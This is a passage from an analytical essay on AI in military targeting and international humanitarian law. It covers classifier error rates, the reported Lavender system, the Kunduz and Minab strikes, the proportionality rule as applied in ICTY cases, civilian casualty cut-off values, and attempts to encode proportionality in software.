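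The classifier is still right about 98.7 per cent of the population, and a supplier could truthfully advertise that figure. The share of flags that are wrong is much higher than the overall error rate because non-fighters outnumber fighters by about 32 to 1. If only 10,000 of the million were fighters, the same classifier would flag 9,000 fighters and 9,900 other people, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. A good test result in one city is therefore weak evidence of how reliable the flags will be in the next, unless fighters are equally common there.

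Someone also has to choose the threshold score above which the system flags a person. The table shows three possible thresholds for the original population. The middle row repeats the example above, and the other two use invented but plausible error rates.

| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Fighters missed | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 18,000 | 970 | 12,000 | 5% |
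| Middle | 27,000 | 9,700 | 3,000 | 26% |
| Loose | 29,100 | 38,800 | 900 | 57% |

Lowering the threshold from middle to loose adds 2,100 fighters and 29,100 other people to the list. About 93 per cent of the people added are therefore not fighters, compared with 57 per cent of the whole list. An officer who knows only the figure for the whole list will badly underestimate the chance that someone who scores just above the loose threshold is not a fighter.

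The threshold sets how much doubt the force will tolerate when it treats someone as a target. The treaty gives no percentage. When Britain joined, it declared that it would apply the presumption only where substantial doubt remained after an assessment. This means a remote possibility need not prevent an attack, but it doesn't set a number either. Whoever sets the threshold is deciding how to apply the doubt rule to thousands of people at once, so a commander with legal advice should set it, not an engineer.

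### Lavender

The best-known example of such scoring is Lavender, the Israeli system that Yuval Abraham described in +972 Magazine. According to his sources, it rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned from data about known members. The reported signs included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. Changing addresses is a much less reliable sign during a war, because people who have fled their homes also do it.

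Abraham reported that the system had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people. Officers had checked a sample of several hundred and found the system right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it had no link to Hamas. The check, as described, concerned affiliation with Hamas, which isn't the same as fighting. One source said that when officers defined an operative more broadly, the system began to mark police and civil defence workers.

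Abraham's sources also said that the only check required before adding a name to the target list was that the person was male, since the armed groups had no known women operatives. A check like this removes very few errors. If 1,000 of the 9,700 people wrongly flagged in the example were women and were removed, 24 per cent of the people left on the list would still not be fighters.

A second program, reportedly called "Where's Daddy?", then alerted officers when a target arrived home. This can introduce another error, because the target's phone may be with his brother. If 74 per cent of the people on a list are fighters and the software locates the right person nine times in ten, only about two-thirds of the attacks will be aimed at the intended fighter.

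The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal definitions. Wolf notes that the facts are still disputed and uses the reported system only as an illustration.

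Much depends on what analysts did after the system flagged someone. A list on which a quarter of the names are wrong can be a reasonable starting point for an investigation if analysts then look for separate evidence about each person, but it would be appalling to use it as a list of people to bomb. The published accounts contradict each other about what analysts did, and outsiders can't establish which is right without the records of individual strikes.

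### Two mistakes about buildings

Armed forces also misjudge the status of buildings, even though a building is easier to track than a person who changes phones or hides in a crowd. On 3 October 2015 an American gunship fired on the Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz for about half an hour and killed 42 people. The crew was looking for an intelligence headquarters several hundred metres away that the Taliban had seized.

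The American military's investigation, released in 2016, found that the crew had taken off early and without the no-strike list that included the hospital. The aircraft moved away to avoid a possible missile, and when the crew then entered the correct coordinates, its sensors pointed to an open field. The crew searched for a building that matched a spoken description of the headquarters and settled on the hospital. About a minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their own headquarters, where staff had the no-strike list but didn't notice the match.

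The military concluded that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. MSF rejected an internal inquiry as inadequate and demanded an independent one. Whatever the legal conclusion, checking a pair of coordinates against a list requires neither machine learning nor legal judgement. A simple program could have raised an alarm within that last minute if someone had connected it to both the radio message and the list.

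The weapon that hit the school in Minab on the first day of the war with Iran seems to have gone where planners sent it. Experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Software that compared the building with the target file would have confirmed the match even though the file was wrong.

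The evidence about the site is strong. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that satellite images taken years before the strike show walls, separate entrances and a playground. Weapons analysts identified fragments as parts of an American Tomahawk missile, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. A preliminary American inquiry found that officers had produced the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to a New York Times passage, quoted by FlowingData, that cites people briefed on the inquiry.

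In September 2026 the UN experts found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. They said American forces had been aware of a substantial risk that the building was civilian and had acted recklessly, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The State Department rejected the report. The experts also said that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This differs from the explanation that the file was outdated, although both could be true.

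Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. This is persuasive if staff could practicably have checked the intelligence, and two accounts from unnamed officials suggest that they could. In one, an analyst had noticed changes at the site by 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. In the other, reported by CNN and summarised in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, the Pentagon's target-development software repeatedly warned staff to re-verify old intelligence, but they ignored the warnings for "expediency".

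AI's role is much less certain. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and former officials made a similar argument to Semafor, according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026). Bloomberg later reported that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. None of these accounts shows that software independently chose the school.

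If CNN's sources are right, software detected the problem and people overrode it, but if Bloomberg's are right, people relied on a check that Maven didn't perform. Both accounts could be right if they involve different programs. The Pentagon's report might settle this, but officials planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

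The treaty's presumption in favour of schools didn't help, because it applies only when there is doubt, and a record that labels a building "military" doesn't raise any. The label looks as certain after ten years as on the day an analyst wrote it. A database can at least show the age of each label and block a target from approval until someone has checked it again. Palantir has since added tools to Maven that search for facts that would disqualify a target, and they have found some anomalies, according to a person quoted by Bloomberg. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a simpler proposal to compare target lists automatically with public maps and send any mismatch to a person.

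### Recognising whom not to attack

These tools detect reasons to hold fire, which is a safer use of recognition than finding targets. An attack is lawful only if it meets every legal condition, so recognising a white flag may be enough to stop an attack, but recognising a rifle isn't enough to justify one. The two kinds of error also have different consequences. A civilian may die if a program classifies them as a soldier, whereas classifying a soldier as a civilian may lose the force an opportunity or, in a firefight, expose its own troops.

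Athena AI, from an Australian company of the same name, uses recognition in this way. It looks for signs of surrender or injury, protected symbols and non-combatants, and alerts the operator when a person or object cannot be a target. Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022) say in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* that the developers worked with lawyers, ethicists and a former military legal officer to produce a 70-page framework, which the team reviews every six months. Bornstein works for the company, and the article gives no error rates, so it is evidence of what the developers intended but not of how well the system works.

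Some protected people will be hard for any such system to recognise. A soldier lying still may be wounded, asleep or aiming a rifle. Smoke can hide a red cross, and most civilians carry no sign. An enemy may also illegally fake a surrender to set up an ambush, and after one such ambush soldiers may start to ignore the system's alerts. Even a correct alert may need a human decision, because a hospital can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for attacks and ignores a warning to stop. Roberson and colleagues report that the team asked what would happen if the system mislabelled something or learned from biased data, and keeps a register of these risks.

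The greater danger is that staff will treat the absence of an alert as permission to attack. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are protected sites. Officers checking by hand find 18 and miss 2. Software that finds 80 per cent would miss 4. If the officers keep checking as carefully as before, and their errors are independent of the software's, only 0.4 sites on average will be missed by both. But if they stop checking targets because the software has raised no alert, 4 will be missed, and the force may attack twice as many protected sites as it would have without the software.

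## What does the proportionality rule ask, and why does it have no formula?

Suppose staff have confirmed that the ammunition depot is a military objective and estimate that bombing it would kill three people in the nearby homes. Under the proportionality rule, the commander still has to decide whether three deaths are too many for this depot.

The proportionality rule appears in Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, which Crimes of War's *Art 51* reproduces. It forbids an attack that may be expected to cause incidental civilian deaths, injuries or damage if the harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

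### The wording

Because the rule refers to "expected" harm and "anticipated" advantage, whether a commander complies with it depends on what he could reasonably foresee. An attack may therefore have been lawful even though it killed 40 people whose presence nobody could have discovered. A commander who attacks one lorry expecting to kill 40 people breaks the rule even if the bomb fails to explode.

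The treaty doesn't specify whether "expected" harm means the average forecast, the most likely one, or a bad but plausible one. It therefore doesn't settle whether the law treats a plan that would certainly kill 3 civilians the same way as one with a 5 per cent chance of killing 60.

"Incidental" harm is harm the attacker does not aim to cause. If civilians are the target, the attack is unlawful whatever it would achieve. Human Rights Watch notes that harm to people living beside a military site may count as incidental, but that the attacker must still have tried to find out whether civilians were there. These civilians count even if the enemy broke the law by putting the depot next to their homes. Because the text mentions only civilians, lawyers disagree about whether to count wounded enemy soldiers, whom the law also protects from attack.

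Even the harm side of the comparison includes different kinds of harm. The treaty lists deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, "or a combination thereof", but has no rule for combining them. It gives no way to tell whether killing one person and destroying 50 homes is worse than killing two people and destroying none.

Whether civilian losses are "excessive" depends on the military advantage, so one death can be excessive if the gain is trivial, and 50 may not be if the gain is very large. The ICRC's commentary on the treaty suggested that extensive civilian losses could never be acceptable, whatever the advantage. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, reports that other lawyers heavily criticised this view, partly because they thought it misread the text. The critics seem right about the wording.

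Harm can also exceed the advantage without being "excessive". One group of experts has read the word as meaning a significant imbalance between the two. On that reading, a program that subtracted harm from advantage and rejected every attack with a negative result would reject some attacks that the rule permits.

A "concrete" advantage is specific, not hypothetical or speculative, and a "direct" one follows closely from the attack. Destroying the depot would bring such an advantage if it left an artillery battery without shells this week. Purely political gains don't count, such as the hope that the explosion will persuade the enemy's government to negotiate.

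The advantage of one strike can still depend on others. Suppose the enemy supplies a front over three bridges, any one of which could carry all the traffic. Destroying the first two achieves almost nothing until the third is destroyed too. If staff assess each strike alone, they may judge even one civilian death excessive for either of the first two bridges, and attribute the whole advantage of cutting the supply to the third. When Britain and several other states joined the treaty, they declared that they would consider the advantage of an attack as a whole. This makes sense for the bridges, but someone then has to decide where the attack begins and ends.

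The founding treaty of the International Criminal Court criminalizes only harm that is "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" advantage, according to an article in the journal Justice. So an attack can break the proportionality rule without being a crime that the court could punish. A programmer who learned what "excessive" means only from convictions would set the limit too loosely.

### The reasonable commander

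In 2000 a committee reported to the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, on NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia. NATO aircraft had flown 10,484 strike sorties, and the committee estimated that about 500 civilians had been killed. It recommended against a criminal investigation.

The committee began with two easy cases. An attacker may not bomb a refugee camp whose only military significance is that people there knit socks for soldiers. But a farmer ploughing a field near an ammunition dump should not prevent an air strike on it. Most cases lie between these, and the committee listed four questions that the rule leaves open:

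- What relative values should the commander give to the military advantage and the civilian harm?
- What should he include in each total?
- Over what period and area should he measure them?
- How much danger must he accept for his own forces in order to spare civilians?

An objective function would need answers to all four questions. The committee said that people may have to answer them case by case, and that the relative values should be those of a "reasonable military commander". It conceded that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably choose different values, and that commanders with different training or national histories would not always agree in close cases. It still expected that in many cases reasonable commanders would agree the harm was clearly disproportionate.

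Three years later the tribunal's judges described the test in their judgement on Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. According to the extracts in the ICRC's *Trial Chamber, Judgement and Opinion*, they asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. This prevents a commander from excusing himself by ignoring reports he had, but it gives less guidance on how he should weigh the facts once he knows them.

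The judges applied the rule without a formula to one incident in the case. On 1 June 1993 about 200 people were watching a football tournament in a car park in Dobrinja, a suburb of Sarajevo, when two shells killed more than 10 and injured about 100. The majority found no evidence that the attackers knew about the match, and treated the shelling as indiscriminate. They added that the attack would have been unlawful even if the attackers had known that soldiers were there and had aimed at them. They accepted that the number of soldiers was significant, but reasoned that the expected harm to a crowd of about 200, including many children, would clearly have been excessive.

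The judges didn't say how many soldiers, or how small a crowd, would have changed their answer. Their finding is also weaker as a precedent because it concerns events they did not find had happened. Still, it shows that people can be confident about a clear case without a numerical limit.

In close cases, the wording of the test can decide the result. The Galić judges asked whether a reasonable person could have expected excessive harm. Lawyers also ask whether a reasonable commander could have judged the attack proportionate. If reasonable people would disagree about an attack, it fails the first test and passes the second. Criminal courts have good reason to prefer the second, because they resolve doubt in favour of the accused. That doesn't mean a commander should attack whenever one reasonable person would approve.

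The information can also change during an attack. On 12 April 1999 a NATO aircraft bombed a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia, and a passenger train moved onto it while the first bomb was in the air. The committee thought the crew probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react. The crew then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, and it hit the train as well. At least ten people died. The committee accepted that the bridge was a military objective, but its members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless in using the second bomb. The military reason for destroying the bridge hadn't changed, but the crew now knew that a train was there. The law requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if they discover that the harm would be excessive, so an assessment made before take-off isn't enough.

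The committee also considered cumulative harm. The trial judges in an earlier case, Kupreškić, had suggested that repeated attacks, each of doubtful legality, might together be unlawful. The committee replied that a series of lawful attacks does not become a crime because there are many of them, and it read the judges as calling for an overall comparison of civilian victims with the goals of the campaign. Software that checks attacks one at a time would not make that comparison. It could approve 100 attacks with two expected deaths each without anyone considering whether the campaign's goals justified 200 deaths.

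### The 200-metre margin in Gotovina

In another case at the tribunal, the judges did use a number. In August 1995, Croatian forces commanded by General Ante Gotovina shelled four towns in Krajina, a Serb-held region of Croatia. The trial judges had to decide whether the gunners had aimed at military objectives, which was mainly a question of distinction. They considered separately whether shelling aimed at Milan Martić, the Krajina Serbs' leader, was proportionate.

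The judges decided that any shell landing within 200 metres of a military objective had been aimed at that objective. They treated impacts further away as evidence of an unlawful attack. Largely on this basis, they found the shelling unlawful, and they sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison.

The evidence about accuracy varied widely, according to the ICTY's appeal judgement (2012). One expert gave a margin of error of 18 to 60 metres for similar guns, and Gotovina's artillery commander gave 70 to 75 metres for his own guns. A third witness considered 400 metres acceptable for a first shot. Gotovina's lawyers argued that only 13 impacts would fall outside a 400-metre limit. The prosecution replied that 200 metres was already generous to him.

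The prosecution's reply has some merit. The first expert's figures were for a distance of 14.5 kilometres, but where the trial judges had established the distance, the Croatian guns were 18 to 27 kilometres away. If the error grew in proportion to distance, 60 metres would become about 112 metres at 27 kilometres, still well within 200. But it might grow faster, and wind and temperature also matter. The Croatian forces also used rocket launchers that were less accurate than the guns, and the only estimate for these came from the witness who had suggested 400 metres.

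All five appeal judges agreed that the trial judges had erred in deriving the 200-metre figure. The ICTY's *Judgement Summary* describes the trial judgement as "devoid of any specific reasoning" about where the figure came from. Voudouri reproduces the appeal judges' detailed criticism in *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač*. The trial judges had rejected the 400-metre estimate partly because it didn't account for factors such as wind, but their own figure didn't account for them either.

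Three of the judges acquitted Gotovina. They held that without a reliable margin, even the most distant impacts left reasonable doubt, because the gunners might have been firing at moving military vehicles. Judge Carmel Agius dissented, pointing to at least 50 shells that landed 300 to 700 metres from the nearest military target, according to Sense Centar, an archive of reporting on the tribunal.

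The appeal judges faulted the trial judges for choosing a margin of error that the evidence didn't support, not for using a number. Engineers can measure a gun's margin of error by firing the gun repeatedly under similar conditions, but no comparable test could establish how many civilian deaths would be excessive in an attack on a depot.

### Comparing options and setting a limit

Suppose planners have four ways to attack a target. The table gives each option's chance of success, expected civilian deaths, and three scores. Each score is *Vp* − *d*, where *p* is the chance of success, *d* is the expected civilian deaths, and *V* is the most civilian deaths the commander would accept if success were certain.

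| Option | Chance of success | Expected civilian deaths | Score if *V* = 5 | Score if *V* = 40 | Score if *V* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 6 | −1.5 | 30 | 84 |
| B | 0.85 | 2 | 2.25 | 32 | 83 |
| C | 0.80 | 3 | 1 | 29 | 77 |
| D | 0.60 | 0 | 3 | 24 | 60 |

B is more likely to succeed than C and would kill fewer people, so C can be ruled out whatever *V* is. Software does this kind of comparison well, provided the estimates are accurate enough to tell the two options apart and the table omits nothing important. If C exposed the commander's own troops to much less danger, for example, the commander would have to reconsider it.

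Choosing among A, B and D requires an exchange rate between success and lives. D has the best score if *V* is below 8, B if it is between 8 and 80, and A if it is above 80. The table can't show which range is right.

A good score doesn't make an attack lawful either. Suppose the target is a lorry carrying spare boots and the commander has entered a *V* of 40. B gets the best score, 32, but a reasonable commander would probably regard two deaths as excessive for a load of boots. The score is high because the commander entered a high *V*. To turn the score into a legal test, someone would already have to know the most deaths the law allows for each target, which is what the test was supposed to determine.

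The duty to take precautions is therefore separate from the proportionality rule. The duty requires an attacker to compare the available ways to attack and do what is feasible to reduce civilian harm. Proportionality sets a limit that even the best of these options may exceed. The ICRC says that incidental civilian harm can be lawful only if the attacker meets both requirements.

An attack can meet either requirement and still fail the other. If the target is a missile launcher about to fire on a city, six deaths may not be excessive, so A could pass the proportionality test. But A would probably still be unlawful because the commander could choose B, which is only 5 percentage points less likely to succeed and kills four fewer people on average. If A were the only way to attack the lorry of boots, the commander would have no less harmful method to choose, but the attack would be disproportionate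 and would have to be called off.

It is harder to say whether precautions require D instead of B, because feasibility depends partly on military considerations. Failure may be acceptable if the launcher will still be there tomorrow. Two independent attempts with D would have an 84 per cent chance of success (1 − 0.4²), almost as high as B's, with no expected civilian deaths. If the launcher will fire within minutes, there is no time for a second attempt. Software can help by finding options planners have overlooked, such as attacking twice, which doesn't require a judgement about how many deaths the target is worth.

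### Values without a common scale

A common argument against putting the whole rule into a formula is that lives and military gains have no common unit. The NATO committee made this point, and according to Vestner, so does the US Defense Department's law of war manual. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli scholar of the law of war, likens weighing lives against military gains to comparing apples and oranges, and calls it "an art, not science".

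But people regularly choose between things that have no common unit, such as a higher salary and a shorter commute. Supporters of formalisation add that every such choice implies an exchange rate. A commander who picks B from the table has acted as if *V* were between 8 and 80, even if he never thought about *V*. The civilians near the target bear the consequences either way, so supporters think it would be better to state the number and let others challenge it.

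This is a good argument for openness. It shows less about the law, because the number describes what the commander did rather than what he should have done. The range is also very wide and applies only to this target. Someone who accepts two deaths to destroy a missile launcher might not accept two to destroy a lorry.

Another reply is that regulators already put a monetary value on preventing deaths. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 for a safety measure expected to prevent one death among them, the measure is worth $10 million to them. A transport department can use that figure to decide whether to build a crash barrier. Using it does not require believing that a person is worth $10 million, and refusing to use any figure could lead the department to spend money where it saves fewer lives.

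The comparison with war fails in two ways. The people who pay for the barrier are broadly the same people it protects, but the civilians beside the depot bear the risk of an attack that may benefit only the attacking side. There is also no price for denying the enemy the use of a bridge, as there is for building a barrier. Valuing lives in dollars would therefore not be enough to compare them with the military advantage.

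This objection would apply even to better AI. Such AI could estimate a commander's implied exchange rate more precisely from his past choices and predict what other officers would choose, but neither result would show that a particular rate was acceptable.

### An open-textured word in a changing context

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive carefully. A machine can enforce a speed limit, but what counts as careful driving is different in fog than on a clear day. The treaty's word "excessive" sets a standard. Its drafters could not list every target and every kind of civilian harm in advance, so they left the judgement to whoever would know the circumstances.

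The vagueness is also partly deliberate. Vestner observes that states have kept this law indeterminate because they want freedom of action, and that an expert meeting the ICRC convened in 2016 did little to clarify the proportionality rule. States have never agreed on a precise meaning that programmers could encode.

Standards do have clear cases, though, and software could warn about attacks that resemble them, such as an attack on a few soldiers in a crowd of 200. A force can also adopt a fixed limit stricter than the law. If it refuses every attack expected to kill a civilian, it will reject A, B and C. Provided its estimates are right, it won't approve an attack with excessive civilian deaths, but it will also reject some lawful attacks.

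A related objection is that military advantage depends on context, as with the supply bridge that lost its value once the front had moved. Critics of machine learning argue that a trained model judges an attack by its resemblance to past examples, while the law requires someone to judge each attack in its own circumstances. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, makes a similar argument about a different rule, which limits how much force a state may use in self-defence. He thinks such abstract and context-driven ideas would be "very difficult to translate into computer code".

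Better AI could remove much of this objection, which applies most strongly to a classifier that receives a fixed list of measurements. A language model can process the operation order, recent intelligence and the commander's explanation of why the target matters now. It might identify a connection that a tired officer has missed. Vestner also expects software to simulate the military consequences of an attack, such as how far the enemy's stocks would fall.

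Some context would still be missing if nobody had written it down, or if the people who knew it had not shared it with the staff. Human advisers face the same problem, although they can phone someone and ask. Even with every relevant fact, a model would still need a measure of how much harm those facts justify.

### No answer key

To learn proportionality from examples, a model would need many attacks correctly labelled "excessive" or "not excessive". Courts have decided too few cases to provide them, and those cases tend to be extreme. Military files contain far more examples, but they record which attacks commanders approved, so a model trained on them would also learn to imitate any mistaken approvals.

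Researchers could instead ask 100 experienced commanders about the same invented attack. If 70 approved it, a model might learn to predict that figure very accurately, but that would not mean the attack had a 70 per cent chance of being lawful. The legal test concerns what a reasonable commander could decide, and more than one answer may be reasonable. The attack might still be lawful if only 30 approved it, though if only two did, they might be unreasonable. The law sets no percentage below which a minority view stops being reasonable.

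The survey would still be useful, because a commander who learned that 98 of his 100 colleagues would refuse the attack should reconsider it. A more capable model could predict such responses with little effort and for more detailed cases, but it couldn't supply the missing answers, because people disagree about them.

### Inconsistent human judgement

This disagreement is also a problem for defenders of human judgement. The NATO committee accepted that a commander's training and background could affect the result. Two villages with the same number of residents, near equally important targets, might therefore receive different protection because different officers were on duty, whereas a fixed formula would at least treat them alike.

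It would do so only if someone had already decided that the targets were equally important. With a single *V* for every target, the program would accept as many deaths for the lorry of boots as for the missile launcher. If officers instead entered an importance score for each target, they could disagree about the scores just as they disagreed about proportionality. Much of the inconsistency would remain in the scores, where it would be harder to see.

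A more promising use of calculation is to show commanders where their own decisions conflict. Suppose an officer chooses B over D in the morning, which implies that *V* is at least 8. In the afternoon he refuses a plan against a similar target, although it would raise the chance of success by 30 percentage points for one expected death. That implies that *V* is at most about 3.3 (1 ÷ 0.30). Software could flag the conflict and prompt him to explain it, without having to determine which decision was right. He may have a good reason, such as a difference in urgency that the figures don't include. If he has none, he should reconsider one of the decisions.

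### Making parts of the rule more objective

Vestner gives the fullest account of how AI could make the law itself more precise. In the first stage, "mechanisation", targeting comes to depend more on data and algorithms. In the second, "objectivisation", armed forces have to put numbers on legal terms that they previously left to judgement, because software needs definite instructions. He expects preset levels of statistical certainty to replace, at least partly, the standard of the reasonable commander. Commanders would then begin to use the same numbers even when deciding without AI.

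His argument is most convincing for the factual questions the law raises, such as how many people are in a building or how likely a warning is to reach them. Ignoring a good estimate of these things does not improve a commander's judgement.

Even here, a threshold can discard important information. Vestner suggests, as an example, that a force might treat a precaution as not feasible if it conflicts with military needs and has less than a 20 per cent chance of preventing civilian harm. A warning with a 10 per cent chance of saving 200 people would fall below that threshold, although it would save 20 lives on average. A precaution with a 90 per cent chance of saving one person would pass, although it would save only 0.9 lives on average. A sensible calculation would have to include the number of people at risk as well as the chance of success.

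Vestner also expects armed forces to quantify "excessive" if they use AI for proportionality assessments, and cites an academic model that already assigns weights to civilian harm and military advantage. An army can do this for its own software, but a number chosen by one defence ministry doesn't change what "excessive" means in the treaty.

The rule's meaning could change if enough states accepted the same number. Vestner thinks allies who share methods may move towards common standards, though he acknowledges that states may avoid fixed figures to keep their freedom of action. If states did agree on a number, the objection from open texture would be much weaker, and programmers would have a legal limit to enter. More capable AI could not replace this political agreement between states, and the number they chose could still be a bad one.

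### Who answers for the decision

The treaty requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions, including refraining from disproportionate attacks. A program can't stand trial or explain itself to a bereaved family. Critics conclude that a person must make the proportionality judgement.

A commander who follows a score is still responsible for the attack, but he may not be able to give reasons for it. If a court asks why he thought six deaths were not excessive when he chose option A, it isn't enough to reply that A scored 84. He would also have to explain why *V* was 100, and he may not be able to if a contractor chose that figure years earlier without knowing anything about this target or the people living near it.

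Better AI might help the commander by setting out the facts, the alternatives and the arguments against the attack more clearly than his staff could. It might even write a better justification than he would. If he read and accepted its reasons, he could be held to them, which is an improvement over an unexplained score. But if he merely signed them, the court would learn more about the software's reasoning than about his own.

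Some legal scholars also object on moral grounds. They argue that deciding whether an attack is worth a civilian's life requires an understanding of death, which a machine can't have because it has no morality and cannot die. They object to who makes the decision, even when the decision is right, so evidence of better results would not answer their objection. Someone who cares mainly about how many civilians survive would instead want to know whether the software's advice led to fewer deaths than a commander's unaided judgement.

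## What have attempts to compute proportionality achieved?

Despite these objections, armed forces have put numbers on acceptable civilian harm for more than 20 years, and researchers have tried to write software to make the whole comparison. In each attempt, somebody had to decide how much harm a given advantage justifies, though it isn't always easy to tell who.

### Casualty limits

The simplest attempt is the American non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which Adams (2017) defines as the largest number of possible civilian and non-combatant casualties in one attack that a particular decision-maker has the authority to accept. The collateral damage estimate determines how senior the person who decides must be. If the limit is 10 and staff expect an attack on a depot to kill three civilians, the local commander can decide alone. If they expect it to kill 12, he has to ask someone more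 senior, who, according to Defense Daily, might be the regional commander or even the defense secretary.

The limit on civilian casualties has varied a lot. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) gives limits of 30 for the 2003 invasion of Iraq and 35 for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008, which the legal scholar Gregory McNeal pieced together from leaked documents and testimony. The air campaign against ISIS began with a limit of zero, which a strike at Hatra in Iraq violated, according to BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*. By April 2016 the tolerance had risen as the strategy shifted towards recapturing cities, according to Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016). McDonell (2017), in an opinion article, put the limit for Afghanistan at zero because civilian deaths harmed relations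 with the Afghan government.

These figures can't be interpretations of "excessive", because the word means the same in both countries. A defender could reply that targets in Iraq offered more military advantage, which would be a legal reason to accept more harm there. Keeping an allied government happy is a political reason, and a good one for being stricter than the law requires, but it isn't evidence of where the legal limit lies.

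The limit also does not depend on what the attack would achieve. If the limit were 10 and staff expected eight deaths, a commander could bomb the lorry of spare boots without asking permission, although the attack would almost certainly be unlawful. If they expected 12, he would need permission even to destroy a missile launcher about to fire on a city, which might well be lawful. An estimate below the limit therefore means only that the commander may make the legal judgement himself.

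The law compares harm and advantage in each attack separately, as JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule* (2025) stresses. The proportionality rule therefore doesn't restrain the total harm across a campaign.

Someone also has to decide who counts in the estimate of incidental harm. Adams argues that wounded enemy fighters are not non-combatants and that the law doesn't protect them from such harm. If five of them are in a house beside the target, the estimate is zero if the staff agree with him and five if they don't.

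In *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value*, Graham (2018) rejects the charge that using such a limit is a war crime, because the International Criminal Court's treaty requires a guilty state of mind. Even if he is right, a particular attack could still be unlawful. The Pentagon removed the limit from its doctrine in 2018, and Defense Daily later reported that officials and outside advocates were discussing its future, including whether to replace it with something non-numerical.

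### The limits reported for Gaza

The New York Times reported that an Israeli order of 7 October 2023 allowed mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had often approved strikes only if they expected no civilian harm, though sometimes they could risk five lives and, rarely, 10 or more. The newspaper also reported that the military limited the number of civilians endangered by all strikes to 500 a day, but dropped this limit after two days. In +972 Magazine, Abraham's sources gave a similar limit per strike of 15 or 20 civilians for a junior fighter whom Lavender had marked, and more than 100 for some senior commanders.

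The Israeli military's reply was again that officers assess each target individually, and that they do not attack when they expect excessive harm.

If officers treated 20 as the limit of their authority and then assessed each attack individually, the rule worked like the American one. But nobody made the legal judgement if they assumed that any attack within the limit was proportionate. Using the same figure for thousands of junior fighters is hard to reconcile with weighing each attack, because one fighter may be about to fire rockets while another has no part in the current fighting. That doesn't prove officers skipped the assessment, though, and Lawfare notes that some experts refuse to draw firm conclusions about any particular attack without an investigation on the ground.

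### Arkin's governor and adjustable thresholds

In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the American roboticist Ronald Arkin describes an "ethical governor", software he designed to restrain armed robots. It sits between the program that proposes an attack and the weapon, and it permits the attack only if the robot's orders require it and no prohibition applies. It then searches the available weapons and firing positions for a way to attack that keeps expected damage within an acceptable level. If it finds none, the robot doesn't fire.

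The prohibitions are constraints like those in weapon-target assignment, and they work well if the robot recognises what it is looking at. The acceptable level of damage, however, rises with the importance of the target, and people have to judge both how important the target is and how much damage that justifies. Arkin's design shows how a machine could apply those judgements, but not how anyone could establish that they are right.

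Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, both specialists in the law of war, were more cautious in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013). They doubted that machines would soon be able to judge military advantage. They suggested that people could set a conservative limit on the civilian harm acceptable for destroying each type of target, such as a tank, and adjust it as the battle changed.

This improves on a single limit for a whole region, because a tank and a lorry carrying boots can have different limits. But the military value of destroying two tanks can differ just as much. Suppose the limit for tanks is normally two civilian deaths, and an operator raises it to five while enemy tanks are breaking through towards a town. If the attack collapses and nobody lowers the limit for three hours, the weapon will be allowed to kill up to five civilians to destroy a retreating tank during that time. A very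 low limit would avoid most such mistakes.

### Targeting rules as formulas

Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, go furthest in writing the law as code. Their 2022 position paper describes a hypothetical system that could run a weapon or advise a commander. An attack passes its proportionality test if

$$\frac{IH}{MA} \le p$$

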